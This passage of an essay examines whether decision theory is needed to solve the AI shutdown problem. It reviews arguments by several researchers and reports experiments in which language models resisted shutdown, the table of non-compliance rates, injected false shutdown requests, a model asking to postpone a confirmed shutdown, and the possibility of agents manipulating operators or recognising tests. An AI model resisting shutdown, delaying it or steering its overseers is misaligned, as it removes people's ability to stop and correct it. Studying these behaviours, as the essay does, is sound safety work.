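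The five-and-ten argument also doesn't carry over directly to a large neural network, which could read every one of its own weights without being able to prove what it will do next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) refers to "deep unanswered questions" about ordinary counterfactuals too, although people in many fields use them every day.

### Why theory might have to come first

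Soares and Fallenstein argue that designers who can't define a good decision in theory are probably not ready to build something that approximates one. To show why good test results are not enough, they describe an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit. Instead, it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. In a simulation, the same algorithm would have evolved an ordinary oscillator.

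They also consider what to do if the theory proves too hard to finish in time. People could ask the AI to work out which decision theory they would have wanted with more time to think. But they would have to trust the AI's decisions enough to let it make that one.

Demski and Garrabrant make a weaker claim. They worry that people will build powerful systems using basic concepts that don't fit agents inside the world, and they doubt that ordinary work on capabilities will clear up the confusion. They don't expect a real system to cause a disaster because it is "bad at counterfactuals", and in most cases they don't link a puzzle directly to a particular failure. The worry is reasonable but hard to test, because it predicts no specific failure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 account of why alignment is hard relies on more concrete evidence, namely that one shutdown proposal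 after another has failed.

### Why it might not

An ordinary causal model can represent a button that stays unpressed, and a random erasure does not require a causal model. An agent still has to compare its own possible actions, but a chess program does that well by trying moves in a model of the game that does not contain the program. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this separation between agent and model is likely to break down as systems become more capable. If it did, some of the resulting failures would be easy to see. An agent that keeps taking the $5 is useless, and its developers would have a strong commercial reason to fix it. Retro blackmail is more worrying, because the agent could perform well for years before it resisted a patch.

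The AI researcher Paul Christiano would rather train for corrigibility than derive it from a formula. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, he argued that an agent trained to do what its overseer would want in the short term would also help the overseer stay in control, since overseers want that. Unlike an indifferent agent, it would have a reason to keep its off switch working and to build obedient successors. Christiano also expected an approximately corrigible agent to help people find and correct its remaining faults, so the training would not have to be perfect. However, training might produce an agent that behaves this way only while people can check.

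Anthropic has taken a similar approach with the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. It seeks Claude's support for this by giving reasons, including that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, rather than by using an indifference formula.

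In *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019), Dai says the research is meant to help people understand rationality and how flawed decision procedures could make AI unsafe, not to supply the theory that a superintelligent AI will follow or to prove that an AI has no such flaws. He doubts that people will settle decision theory conclusively in the foreseeable future, so he thinks any potentially superintelligent AI must be able to find and fix flaws in its own decision theory. One commenter replied that guaranteeing this would amount to solving decision theory. Another asked why Dai had not picked a different open problem in AI safety, since some are just as philosophical and have more direct uses.

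These positions can be tested on failures from the earlier designs by asking whether a finished theory of logical counterfactuals would have repaired them:

- **The coin and the arm:** No, because the coin, the arm and the button are ordinary physical things, and do(no press) already removes the agent's reason to build the arm.
- **Messages from erasure worlds:** Only in part, because the theory might settle whether a hostile AI has any reason to write to a world where the erasure never happened, but people would still need a safeguard such as suspending their oracles after each erasure.
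- **The ambiguity of inaction:** No, because the theory could at best help to calculate what happens when the hospital's AI is off, silent or replaced, and somebody would still have to choose among the three.

The theory would matter more for an oracle whose question would become easier if its copies distorted their answers. The oracle has a reason to distort its own answer only if it assumes that its copies will answer as it does, so the choice of logical counterfactual determines whether it is honest. A theory that treats the copies' answers as linked could therefore make the oracle dishonest.

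### How hard is the shutdown problem?

The argument for theory also assumes that ordinary methods will not produce agents that shut down when asked. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers agents that are about to cause an existential catastrophe and have been asked to stop. He argues that the usual arguments for this claim don't apply to such agents without substantial further assumptions.

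One argument that an agent will resist shutdown is that staying on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad answers that a catastrophe would ruin many of the same goals, and that an agent may also care about what people want. Another argument is Thornley's theorem that an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down changes the situation, partly because it is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 if all goes well and −500 if it leads to catastrophe, and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, carrying on is worth 9.9 − 5 = 4.9. If an urgent request raises that estimate to 10%, carrying on is worth 9 − 50 = −41, and the agent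 prefers to shut down.

The third argument Thorstad criticises is a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about situations unlike any in training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. For every such function that leads the agent to choose shutdown in the new situation, they can build another that doesn't, by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. The chance that the agent chooses shutdown is then at most about a half, and it falls as the number of such states grows. Thorstad objects that trained systems can apply what they have learned to new situations, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

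These are fair criticisms of what the theorems prove, but Thorstad's replies also depend on assumptions. A request changes the agent's estimate only if the agent believes people know something it doesn't, and the −500 is right only if the agent already regards the catastrophe as bad. The shutdown button exists for cases where designers got the agent's goals wrong. So the dispute is about what training instils in the agent, which the theorems can't settle.

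Thorstad also argues that the remedies impose a "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance. His example is the training that makes an agent choose at random between short and long runs. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or press a button to get a longer run with 100 coins. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100, while the trained agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. The designers partly intended this loss, since an agent that always extends its run to achieve more is the kind they were worried about. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how often agents would otherwise resist.

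### What models do when people ask them to stop

Thorstad regards an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) as the most comprehensive test of this. They gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems, with a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, they warned the models that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

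Instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they made clear that this applied even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". In a follow-up, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also told three leading models that complying meant continuing to use the command, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they gave the models a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. This is hard to explain if the models were trying to preserve themselves, and suggests that they were putting an unfinished task ahead of an unclear instruction.

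In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) followed with a much larger test, *ShutdownMod*. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. They used 150 programming and command-line tasks, six kinds of request and ten points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in total. The models could check whether a request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with human developers.

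The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another set in which they hid a false shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read during its task. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks, where non-compliance was highest.

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
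| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check who sent a request, the models that obeyed real requests most readily also tended to be the easiest to stop with a false one. A signature check, which is ordinary security engineering and needs no theory of counterfactuals, greatly reduced non-compliance for most of the models. But in the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was real. Kimi K3 confirmed one scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix.

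Such results are good evidence about how current models respond to a plain request during ordinary work. They also show that training and clear instructions can bring the failure rate close to zero without any indifference formula. They are much weaker evidence about rare failures. Four of the seven models complied in all 3,000 of their tests on the developers' sessions, but a true failure rate of 0.1% would be compatible with that result even if the tests were independent. They were not fully independent, because they reused the same 50 sessions. The models may also have recognised the tests. Other language models judged how much the benchmark recordings looked like evaluations, and their average scores were above 0.9 out of 1 even before the shutdown request appeared.

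Biyani and colleagues point out that the models had just received their goals in their instructions. A model that had acquired a goal of its own in training might resist more. Their tests also begin only after a request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would count as fully compliant.
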